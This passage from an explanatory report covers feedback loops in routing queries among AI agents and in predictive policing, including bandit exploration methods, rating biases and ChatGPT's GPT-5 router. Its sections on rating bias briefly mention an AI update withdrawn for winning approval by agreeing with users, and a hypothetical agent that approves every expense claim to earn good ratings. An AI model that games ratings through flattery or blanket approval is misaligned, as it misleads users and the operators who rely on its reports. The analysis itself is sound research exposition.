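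The correction was also incomplete and expensive. In some runs, the top three carriers still had more than 60% of first choices at the end. In the standard setup, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month. Ezaki and colleagues got a better result by showing shippers how much room each carrier had left that day. This reduced the top three's share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains, because fewer loads piled up at full carriers or went undelivered.

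Displaying a popularity score had no clear effect, unlike the visible counts in the song experiment. The shippers had prices and other facts to consider, while the song agents chose from titles alone. But each version of the display had only five runs, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

### Capacity limits in a router

A router can create the same kind of refusals by limiting the share of queries any agent may receive, whatever its score. Suppose agent A in the expenses assistant has a score of 0.70 and receives all 1,000 monthly questions, while B, the better agent, has only its one thumbs-down. The operator then caps each agent at 90%, so B gets 100 questions a month. If one user in five votes, B collects 20 ratings a month. B's chance of scoring above 0.70 is 63% after one month and about 92% after three, even if it has received only these overflow questions until then.

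With the cap, the company loses 90 good answers a month instead of 100 while A leads. After B takes over, the company keeps losing ten a month because A gets the overflow. Regret therefore still grows linearly, but at a tenth of the rate without the cap.

A technical limit, such as the number of requests a vendor accepts per minute, works only if the leading agent reaches it. It can also produce misleading ratings. If A reaches its limit only at the end of the month, when staff submit their most complicated claims, B will get mostly hard questions. Suppose B answers 65% of these well and A would manage 55%. B's score then settles near 0.65, below A's 0.70, although B is better at both easy and hard questions. The router can avoid this by picking the questions it sends to B at random throughout the month.

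With more than two agents, a greedy router sends the overflow to whichever agent ranks second. In the freight market, some shippers cared most about price and others about reliability or size, so refused loads went to many different carriers. A router with one score per agent has only one ranking, so the overflow always goes to the next agent on the same list. Under a 90% cap, a third agent would get nothing, and it would receive queries only if the cap were below 50%. With 20 agents, the last in the ranking gets queries only if the cap is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. With a cap that low, all the agents receive almost equal shares, and the scores hardly affect how queries are divided.

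## Predictive policing: how allocation by past records amplifies a bias

A police force divides its patrols among districts, much as a router divides queries among agents. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. But officers mostly find crime where they patrol, so the software's earlier decisions influence the records it uses later. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the effects of this loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

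### An urn with two colours

The simplest model has one officer and two districts, here called North and South. An urn holds red balls for North and black balls for South. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The balls stand for recorded crimes, so a district with twice as many records as the other is twice as likely to get the next patrol.

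The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Ball drawn | Crime found | Red balls | Black balls | North's chance of the next patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Red | Yes | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Red | No | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | Red | Yes | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | Black | Yes | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | Red | Yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |

South's only patrol found a crime, while one of North's four found nothing. North is still twice as likely to get the next patrol, because the urn tracks the number of crimes found without adjusting for the number of patrols.

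If patrols are equally likely to find crime in both districts, each should get half of them. Ensign and colleagues show that the split instead settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends with more than three quarters of the patrols. A longer history makes the outcome less random but preserves any imbalance it contains. Two districts of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 past incidents. If the urn started with those numbers of balls, the first district's share would usually end within about three percentage points of 62%, even if the true crime rates were identical.

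When the rates differ slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in North and 11% in South. South's fair share of patrols is 11/21, or 52%, but its actual share approaches 100% in the long run, with probability 1. By a rough calculation, though, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour typically needs hundreds of billions of patrols before South gets 90% of them. Until then, early luck matters more than the difference in crime rates. South's share grows faster if the difference is larger, or if the system forgets old records, which gives each new one more influence.

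Unlike a greedy router, the urn never quite excludes a district, but the imbalance can grow anyway.

### Discounting records from frequent visits

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball has the other colour. Let p be North's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in North and South. Then

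P(add a red ball) = p × a × (1 − p)

P(add a black ball) = (1 − p) × b × p

Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio a to b, whatever the current split. The ratio of red to black balls in the urn therefore approaches the true ratio of the crime rates.

For example, suppose North gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, and a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. Officers record about 90 crimes in North and 10 in South. The correction keeps a tenth of North's records and nine tenths of South's, which leaves about nine from each. Some bandit routers similarly weight each rating according to the agent's chance of being chosen.

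A trust score largely avoids the urn's error because it is a rate rather than a count, as in the earlier comparison of two songs.

Neither method corrects the records themselves. Ensign and colleagues assume that what officers find on each visit reflects the true crime rate, and warn that their correction might fail if it does not. Suppose officers write up every offence they see in North but only half of those in South. The 1,000 patrols then produce 90 records in North and five in South. The correction leaves nine in North and 4.5 in South, so North gets two thirds of the patrols even though the districts are equally safe.

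### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records. The figures don't include feedback, because the simulated patrols added no new crimes to the data.

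To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. Over the simulated year, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the targeted places relative to the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so this test shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model. Based on estimated drug use, the Oakland district with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols shared between it and the second-ranked district. In simulations of 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% daily chance of being discarded, the top-ranked district ended up with all the patrols. The correction brought its share close to 56.7%. Applying the correction to PredPol's algorithm, by filtering the records beforehand, also helped, though the predictions stayed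 noisy.

Crimes reported by residents also limit the loop, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is there. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the urn's formula gives the first district about 60%. That is much closer to 56.7%, but the result assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to call the police. Ratings that don't depend on a router's own choices, such as those from Arena's blind battles, similarly limit the loop in routing.

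The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use any predictions PredPol had made. Another objection was that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac respond to this in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked. They say they chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. The Markup also describes a Los Angeles study by PredPol's founders, which found about the same arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was fair, since analysts often work from the same records.

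The loop may also amplify bias less steadily in practice. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems with crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but it could subside when reported crime shifted to other neighbourhoods, and then grow again.

### When one group outvotes another

User ratings can also violate the assumption behind the correction, because the same agent may serve some people better than others. In this invented example, 80% of raters belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2. The router sends a small random share of queries to each of the two agents, so both keep getting ratings.

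| | Agent X: good answers | Agent Y: good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Pooled score, group 2 at 20% of raters | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Pooled score, group 2 at 10% of raters | 0.77 | 0.71 |

X's pooled score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, so almost everyone gets X. Group 2 gets a bad answer half the time, even though an available agent would serve it well.

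Some of the dissatisfied users then stop using the assistant, and group 2 shrinks to 10% of raters. The gap between the scores triples from 0.02 to 0.06, though neither agent has changed. X's score also rises, so the operator may think the service has improved.

The wider gap makes the decision harder to reverse. Suppose Y's vendor improves it by four percentage points for everyone. Y would then lead 0.76 to 0.74 with the original mix of raters, but would still trail 0.75 to 0.77 with the new mix.

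Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this kind of departure. In their model, the number of users in a group changes from one round to the next as follows:

next users = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. Suppose 80 new users from group 1 and 20 from group 2 arrive each month, and the share of each group who stay equals its share of good answers. If everyone gets X, group 2 falls from 20% of users to just under 10% in ten months. It eventually levels off at 9%, with 40 users to group 1's 400.

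A system can do more damage when it retrains on the data of the remaining users. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups started with equal numbers and nearly equal accuracy. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems with 1,000 survey responses from online workers. The workers typed tweets written in either African-American English or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. A training method that gives more weight to cases with large errors raised the share of the African-American English group who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85, but left the other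 group slightly worse off. The workers were copying assigned tweets, so the test measured how well each system handled a dialect, not how speakers of that dialect would behave.

This method doesn't require knowing which group each user belongs to, but it would not help a router that has only anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The method would give bad ratings more weight, and Y has more bad ratings than X overall, so X would stay ahead. If the router could average each user's ratings first, the averages would show that X satisfies a fifth of its users only half the time, while Y satisfies every group at least 70% of the time. Even then, false data from an attacker can look like an unhappy minority, as Hashimoto and colleagues warn.

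### Biases in real ratings

In a study run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, preferences among AI models differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in blind pairs. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Some of these shifts may be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But a company whose younger staff do most of the voting could end up with an agent that its older staff like less.

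Votes also vary with how an answer is presented. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a blind voting site run by the French government. After accounting for which models wrote the answers, they found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance. For length, the same increase went with 8.3% higher odds, and for varied vocabulary, 16.8% higher odds. For bold text, the figure was 15.8% in single-turn conversations but only 3.1% in those with several turns.

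These effects are small, but many agents differ by similarly small amounts. If bold text raised the odds of a thumbs-up by the same 11%, a score of 0.72 would rise to 0.74, and Y would match X. Nobody has shown that the 11% figure, which comes from paired votes, also applies to thumbs ratings. On Compar:IA, adjusting for all measured presentation features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

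It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.70, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.64. Good models may structure their answers well because structure makes answers clearer, and adjusting for it would then discount part of their quality. Only an experiment that varies the presentation of the same content could show whether this is so. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings until then.

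Asking raters what they value doesn't solve this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. The raters had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Their ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals as to text-based measures of those qualities.

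Other influences are harder to measure. The dataset's description, *compar:IA* (2026), lists response speed and careless reading as possible sources of bias. An answer can also earn good ratings by agreeing with the user, as OpenAI learned from a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025.

### Why exploration doesn't help here

Exploration would give agents X and Y more ratings, but these would come from the same mix of people with the same habits. With 100 ratings each, Y would score higher than X by luck about 38% of the time, and group 2 would then get the agent that suits it. With 10,000 ratings each, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

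The router still needs exploration to detect that Y is better for group 2. But it also has to keep the two groups' ratings separate, because averaging them together would hide Y's advantage for that group.

### Separate scores for each group

With separate scores, group 1 would get X and group 2 would get Y. Each group would then receive good answers 80% of the time, compared with 74% overall when everyone gets X. Just 20 ratings of each agent from group 2 would put Y ahead about 98% of the time, because the two agents differ so much for that group.

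Smaller differences between smaller groups would take longer to detect. Petrova and colleagues handle this by estimating one overall strength for each model and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. The adjustment stays close to zero unless the votes support a larger one. This method shares evidence between groups of people, much as Xia and Wang's shares it between skills.

An employer may not want to record its employees' age or politics, and staff may object. Recording language or department is easier to justify and may matter more for questions about expenses. Separate scores also make sense only if the groups have different needs. If group 2 merely likes more bold text, its score will favour the agent that uses the most. And if both groups reward an agent that approves every claim, splitting the votes won't reveal the problem.

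### Reweighting the raters

An operator can also give more weight to votes from groups that cast less than their share. Petrova and colleagues do this with census data so that their overall ranking represents the population, not just their sample. Suppose that group 2 makes up 30% of a company's staff but casts only 20% of the votes. If the operator weights the votes by each group's share of the staff, X scores 0.71 and Y scores 0.73, so the router switches to Y. The share of good answers then rises from 50% to 80% for group 2 and falls from 80% to 70% for group 1.

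If group 2 really is 20% of the staff, correct weights change nothing, and the group still gets X. Reweighting makes the average represent everyone, but an average can still favour the majority. Reweighting also can't recover the opinions of people who have left. If the operator gives the remaining members of group 2 extra weight to make up for them, the average relies on people who were satisfied enough to stay. As on Arena, large weights also widen the margin of error.

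### Independent graders

Someone other than the user can check whether an answer is correct. For the expenses assistant, the accounts department could compare a sample of answers with the company's policy without seeing the ratings. This would soon expose an agent that approves every claim, even if users rate it highly.

An audit is less useful when two agents are about equally accurate. If X is correct 74% of the time and Y 72%, the accountants would have to grade about 2,700 answers from each agent for X to come out ahead 95% of the time. They also can't decide whether group 2 should prefer a different tone. And they may like bold text as much as other readers do. The operator could check this by giving two sets of graders the same answers, formatted for one set and unformatted for the other.

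The graders should choose their sample at random from each agent's answers. If they checked mostly the agents with the most recorded errors, they would find more errors in those agents because they looked there more often. As in the urn model, those added errors would then lead to more checks of the same agents.

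## FlyRoute and bandit routers: giving little-tried agents a chance

Sending some queries to little-tried agents can supply missing ratings, although it can't correct biased ratings. The operator has to decide how many queries to risk this way, and which ones.

*FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes a router that makes this decision separately for each query. The three work for Huawei and tested the router on the company's support questions from software developers. The router could choose among four agents, for cloud services, AI chips, server hardware and mobile operating systems.

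### One cycle of FlyRoute

FlyRoute keeps a profile of each agent instead of a single score. The profile contains a short description of what the agent can do and a store of questions it has answered well. In the tests, each agent started with its developers' description and five example questions.

Suppose a developer asks how to move a program to a Huawei server. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the four descriptions and the most similar stored questions, and picks the server agent. FlyRoute then calculates an exploration score for each of the other three:

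exploration score = U × R × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − R)), where U = 1 / (1 + √n)

Here n is the number of successes in the agent's store, so U is high for an agent with a thin record. R measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the wording of the question matches the agent's stored questions. With invented values for n and R, the scores might be:

| Agent | Stored successes | Match R | Exploration score |
|---|---|---|---|
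| Cloud services | 400 | 0.6 | 0.034 |
| AI chips | 5 | 0.5 | 0.193 |
| Mobile systems | 5 | 0.1 | 0.045 |

FlyRoute adds up to two agents that score at least 0.06, so here the AI-chip agent also gets the question. The cloud agent isn't added because its record is already long, and the mobile agent isn't added because the question is probably outside its field. If no agent reaches 0.06, FlyRoute tries the highest-scoring ones anyway.

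Li and colleagues added the last factor in the formula to avoid collecting near-duplicates. But with these settings, the score still rises with R all the way to 1, so a near-duplicate always scores higher than a fresher question, though by less than it would without the factor.

Both agents now answer, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. FlyRoute stores the question and answer in the agent's profile if the score is at least 0.7. After every 20 new entries, the language model rewrites the agent's description to match what the agent has done well. The router then has slightly better information for the next query.

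By default, the judge is an AI. In the tests it was the same Qwen3-8B model that chose the agents, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles. An operator could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users instead, but would then have to show users the trial agent's answer as well, because they can only rate answers they see.

The profile also omits failures. An agent that fails 1,000 trials still has its five starting examples and the same high U, so FlyRoute keeps trying it on matching questions, whereas a trust score would have fallen close to zero.

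### What exploration added

Li and colleagues replayed 7,211 real support questions in the order they arrived, then tested the router on another 1,298. Each question had one correct agent, which the router and the judge couldn't see. A router that read only the developers' descriptions chose correctly 72.6% of the time. The five examples per agent raised this to 78.0%, and the full replay raised it to 89.8%.

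They then repeated the replay with other ways of exploring.

| Exploration | Accuracy after 500 questions | Accuracy after all 7,211 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.05% | 88.52% |
| Fixed random share of 30% | 81.90% | 88.52% |
| Random broadcasting | 81.97% | 88.06% |
| FlyRoute's exploration score | 84.05% | 89.83% |

Exploration helped most at the start. After 500 questions, FlyRoute led the version without exploration by three percentage points, or 39 test questions. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.3 points, or 17 questions, which may be partly due to chance, and undirected exploration no longer had any advantage. Storing every answer without consulting the judge lowered final accuracy to 88.4%, about as much as not exploring did.

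Lock-in may still be harmful even though the final difference was small. The four agents work in different fields, so even a router that never explores sends each of them plenty of questions. In the expenses assistant, by contrast, agents A and B compete for the same questions, and one early thumbs-down can exclude B altogether. FlyRoute's accuracy also measures whether the router found the right department, not whether the answer was good. Li and colleagues designed FlyRoute for agents that change, but they acknowledge that their own agents stayed largely the same throughout.

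### Three ways to explore

General methods for this problem come from bandit theory. Suppose A has 14 good ratings out of 20 and B still has its single thumbs-down. Greedy routing would send the next query to A. Three other rules give B a chance.

The router sends a fixed share ε of queries to agents picked at random. With ε = 10% and two agents, B gets at least 5% of all queries, whatever its score.

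**An upper confidence bound.** The router adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's share of good ratings and picks the highest total:

s/n + √(2 ln t / n)

Here s is the number of good ratings the agent has, n is its total number of ratings, and t is the total number of ratings for all agents. With t = 21, A gets 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25 and B gets 0 + 2.47 = 2.47, so the query goes to B. The totals can exceed 1 because they only serve to rank the agents. If B keeps failing, A gets a query again after B receives three more bad ratings.

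With **Thompson sampling**, the router draws a random quality for each agent from its beta curve and picks the agent with the higher draw, as the buyers did in Ma and colleagues' simulated marketplace. If it draws 0.66 for A and 0.71 for B, B gets the query. B has the higher draw 11% of the time.

The table shows how B's chance of getting a query changes after its next rating.

| Rule | B's chance now | After a thumbs-up for B | After another thumbs-down |
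|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | B gets no rating | B gets no rating |
| Random share of 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 11% | 25% | 4% |

A random share is simple, but it keeps losing good answers for as long as it runs. Once B has taken the lead, A still gets 50 of the 1,000 monthly queries, which loses five good answers a month, or about 600 in ten years. By a rough calculation, the upper confidence bound sends A about 940 queries in the first year and only about 860 more in the following nine. That loses about 180 good answers in ten years, just over half of them in the first year. Both totals assume that every user votes and that quality never changes. If A's vendor improved it in year five, the random share would reveal this sooner, because A would still be getting queries every day.

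Queries also differ, so practical routers estimate quality from features of the query. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, use such a rule to choose a model at each turn of a long conversation. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

θ · x + α √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

The vector x describes the query, and θ contains the model's estimated strengths. The matrix A records the features of queries the model has already answered, so the second term is large for queries unlike those. The constant α determines how much the router explores.

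If all queries look alike, this bonus becomes α/√(n + γ), where γ is a small constant. A neglected agent's bonus then stays the same, whereas in the simpler formula it grows slowly with t. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, agent B's total would stay at 0.35 after its thumbs-down while agent A's settled near 0.70, so the router would practically never choose B again. A router that uses an upper confidence bound can therefore still lock in one agent if the operator sets the bonus too low.

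In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei and colleagues compared the three rules on stored benchmark results, weighing quality and price equally. The fixed random share scored 0.656, Thompson sampling 0.643 and the upper confidence bound 0.617. All three used a linear model of how a prompt's features affect quality. A neural network that learned by trying models at random and favouring those that did better than average scored 0.743. So in this test, the way the router modelled the prompt mattered more than its exploration rule.

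### Learning from votes between two answers

Users may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one answer out of ten. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a router that learns from such comparisons. For each query, the router selects two LLMs, shows the user both answers and records which one the user prefers. As in Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the Bradley-Terry model links these choices to each LLM's strength, which depends on the query.

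The router selects the pair of models by a form of Thompson sampling. It randomly draws two guesses about how the models' strengths depend on the query, each with probability proportional to how well it fits past votes. The router then takes the best model under each guess. If these are A and B, the user compares them. If both are A, there is nothing to compare. The method is called "feel-good" Thompson sampling because of a small extra term, which favours guesses that predict a better model than those chosen so far under the other guess.

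Chiang and colleagues define regret over T queries as

Σ [u(best) − (u(first) + u(second)) / 2]

where u is a model's true quality for the query. Showing A and B together costs 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 per query in the expenses example. The router reaches zero regret only when it nominates the best model twice, at which point it stops learning. This definition may overstate the cost to users, who can use the better of the two answers. If the agents' mistakes are independent, at least one answer is good 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94% of the time, more often than with B alone.

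An earlier proof shows that the regret of this method grows no faster than d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T is the number of queries. With four times as many queries, the bound on total regret doubles and the bound on average regret per query halves. But the proof assumes that the features describe queries and models well. When Chiang and colleagues produced the features with a general-purpose text model from OpenAI, regret rose at an almost constant rate, so the router learned very little. The router improved after they trained smaller text models to group questions by subject and described each language model by the subjects it was good at.

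They also tested how the router performs on a new kind of question. It first received 300 questions from five benchmarks, then 420 that included 120 from a sixth. Their trained versions again had lower regret than the general-purpose one.

The experimenters generated the votes for one dataset, RouterBench, from stored benchmark scores. For the other, MixInstruct, they used ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers, so none of the votes came from people. Removing the most ambiguous 15% of MixInstruct questions gave poorer results than removing 8%, perhaps because the larger cut also removed useful examples.

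### When few answers get a rating

In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei and colleagues let the router request ratings instead of waiting for volunteers. With a budget of m ratings over T queries, the router requests one each time an agent has answered another T/m queries. With 12,000 queries and 600 ratings a year, that is one rating for every 20 answers. From all of that agent's unrated answers, the router uses their features to choose the one whose rating would most reduce its uncertainty, which favours kinds of query on which it has little evidence.

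To choose an agent, the router uses an upper confidence bound like the one in MARS, but with a bonus that the proof scales with the logarithm of T. Its regret is then at most of the order of

d × T × √(K / m)

where K is the number of agents and d the number of features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the number of queries and features.

In a test with six models and 60,000 prompts, requesting ratings of past answers worked better than rating whichever answer was current.

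| Ratings allowed | Regret, rating the current answer | Regret, rating a chosen past answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 |

Going from 5,000 to 20,000 ratings halves the theoretical bound, but actual regret fell by only about a third. Having every model answer the same prompt helped far more. Regret was 441 with 2,000 prompts graded for all six models (12,000 grades in total), compared with 1,839 with 10,000 single grades. The router then doesn't need to explore, because every model's estimate improves whichever one it picks, so Wei and colleagues let it choose greedily.

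An expenses assistant could ask an employee a week later whether a particular answer was right. By then she may know whether the hotel room existed, but she may ignore the request. The router in the study, by contrast, received a rating whenever it requested one.

### Weighting ratings by the chance of being chosen

Ratings gathered through exploration can still mislead if agents get different kinds of query. Suppose agents A and B each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones well. Of 1,000 questions, half are hard, and the router sends 90% of the easy ones to A and 90% of the hard ones to B. If every user votes, A gets 430 good ratings out of 500 (86%) and B gets 270 out of 500 (54%), so A seems far better even though the two are equally good.

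A standard correction divides each rating by the probability with which the router chose that agent for that query. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, use it when they update their router. For B, the calculation is:

| Questions | B's chance of getting one | B's good ratings | Good ratings after division |
|---|---|---|---|
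| 500 easy | 10% | 45 | 45 / 0.1 = 450 |
| 500 hard | 90% | 225 | 225 / 0.9 = 250 |

The total is 700 out of 1,000 questions, or 70%, which is B's true quality over all questions. Each of B's rare ratings on easy questions represents the nine easy questions that went to A. The same calculation gives 70% for A.

If the router never sends B an easy question, B has no ratings on easy questions, and the formula would divide by zero. If B gets all the hard questions and answers 250 of them well, its quality over all 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how it would do on the easy ones. No formula can narrow that range without an assumption about those easy questions. Sridhar and colleagues therefore assume that every agent keeps some minimum chance of being chosen, which a router can guarantee by assigning a small share of questions at random.

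Giving an agent a tiny chance of being chosen is only slightly better than giving it none, because its score remains imprecise. If the router randomly sends agent B 10% of 1,000 questions and B answers 70% of them well, the standard error of its corrected score is about eight percentage points. If the router sends it only 1%, each thumbs-up counts as 100, and the standard error is about 26 points.

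The correction also depends on how the router explores. Routing a random share of queries or using Thompson sampling gives each agent a known or calculable chance of being picked. An upper confidence bound rule picks one agent with certainty, so the others have no chance in that round, even if they are picked later. The neural router of Wei and colleagues always picks its first choice in service, so its service logs can't support the correction either.

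The correction also doesn't account for which users choose to rate an answer. If people who get a bad answer from B leave without rating it, the remaining ratings are skewed toward praise, and dividing by the routing probability gives them more weight.

Sridhar and colleagues train a model on past benchmark results to predict how agents that didn't get the query would have scored, and let the router learn from some of these predictions. Accurate predictions reduce the need to explore, but wrong ones can mislead the router about an agent it rarely tries. A second version therefore also runs an ordinary bandit router that learns only from real results, and relies more on whichever of the two is doing better.

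### A positive score without a single query

Designers of ranking systems sometimes promise that newcomers will stay visible because their scores can't fall to zero. In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) prove such a result for AgentRank-UC, a ranking for a future web where AI agents hire one another. It extends PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

AgentRank-UC calculates one rank from how often other agents use an agent and another from how well it performs. The usage rank x satisfies

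x = α Pᵀx + (1 − α) v

The matrix P records which agents call which others, and v gives each agent a starting share. An agent with no calls still receives its part of the second term, so its usage rank is at least (1 − α) times its starting share. The performance rank has a similar minimum, and so does the final score, which combines the two ranks.

The proof is correct, but the guaranteed share can be small. With 100 agents, equal starting shares and α = 0.85, the usual PageRank value, the guaranteed share is 0.15/100 = 0.0015, while the average score is 0.01. If callers chose agents in proportion to their scores, a newcomer with only the guaranteed share would get about one call in 667. If they always chose the agent with the highest score, the newcomer would get none.

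Agent B in the lock-in example also has a positive score but gets no queries. A minimum score guarantees a newcomer some chance of being chosen only if the selection rule gives every agent with a positive score a nonzero probability of selection.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh use such a rule in their own simulations. Their callers choose partly at random, with better odds for higher-ranked agents, which they say avoids lock-in. A good newcomer that joined in the 18th of 40 rounds rose in the ranking. But the callers also had a noisy estimate of each agent's true competence, which hinted that the newcomer was good before anyone had tried it. Employees who meet a new expenses agent have no such hint. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much the guaranteed score helped the newcomer, as opposed to random choice and the competence estimates.

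### Who pays for the trials

Exploration sends some users to an agent that the operator knows may be worse. Suppose a newcomer answers 60% of questions well and the established agent 80%. Sending fifty trial queries to the newcomer then produces, on average, ten fewer good answers. Ten dull replies in small talk do little harm, but if the questions are about drug doses, ten more patients could get wrong advice, and the benefit to later patients doesn't undo that harm.

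Never exploring can also harm users. In the lock-in example, users get 100 fewer good answers a month under greedy routing, and nobody notices because nobody sees how B would have answered. If the agents gave medical advice, keeping the worse one for years could harm far more people than a short trial. This is a reason to test B, but the test doesn't have to involve patients who rely on the answer.

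Alternatively, an operator can have both the established agent and the little-tried one answer, but show the user only the established agent's reply. A qualified grader then checks the hidden reply. FlyRoute's design would allow this, since its extra agents answer alongside the first choice. The operator pays for the extra answers and the grading, and gets no user rating for the hidden reply.

Another option is to explore only on harmless queries. This protects patients, but the new agent then has no chance of being chosen for serious questions. A good record in small talk is little evidence that it can handle drug doses, and weighting the ratings can't make up for the missing data. For high-stakes questions, the operator needs tests before release, followed by approval of the new routing policy.

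### Where the evidence comes from

None of the seven studies in this section collected ratings from live users.

| Study | Queries | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Real support questions, replayed | Qwen3-8B as judge |
| Wei and colleagues (limited feedback) | RouterBench and Nectar | Stored scores, from GPT-4 for Nectar |
| Chiang and colleagues | RouterBench and MixInstruct | Votes simulated from scores, or made by ChatGPT |
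| Wei and colleagues (bandit feedback) | RouterBench and two question-answering datasets | Comparison with the correct answer, or GPT-4 |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Routing benchmarks | Benchmark results |
| Wang and colleagues | Two benchmarks of long conversations | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
| Krishanamachari and Rajesh | Simulated calls | Random draws from each agent's assigned quality |

Researchers who replay stored results know how every model would have answered, so they can measure regret exactly, which is impossible in a live service. But a benchmark supplies a rating whenever the router needs one, while real users may not rate an answer and may leave after a bad one. Prompt-to-Leaderboard learned from real votes but didn't explore.

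The missing votes could slow exploration considerably. With a random share of 10%, agent B gets 50 expenses questions a month. If one employee in 20 rates the answer, B receives about 30 ratings in a year.

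## ChatGPT: a router trained on user signals and an update that had to be withdrawn

A service can also learn from what users do, without relying on ratings. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that learned partly from those users' behaviour. Four months later, it removed the router for everyone on free and low-cost plans. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had trained a model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had to withdraw it within days.

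### A choice between fast and slow

GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, which answered most questions, with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Users had previously picked from a list of models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling that list a "very confusing mess".

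The router chose between the two models for users. According to the GPT-5 system card, a document OpenAI published with the models, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models took over.

A reasoning model is usually better at hard problems but slower and more expensive to run, whereas nobody knew which of expenses agents A and B was better. The router had to predict whether a particular answer would improve enough to justify the wait. One trust score per model would be useless for this, because a greedy router would send every question to the same model.

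OpenAI wrote that the router was "continuously trained on real signals", such as when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness.

### What the three signals measure

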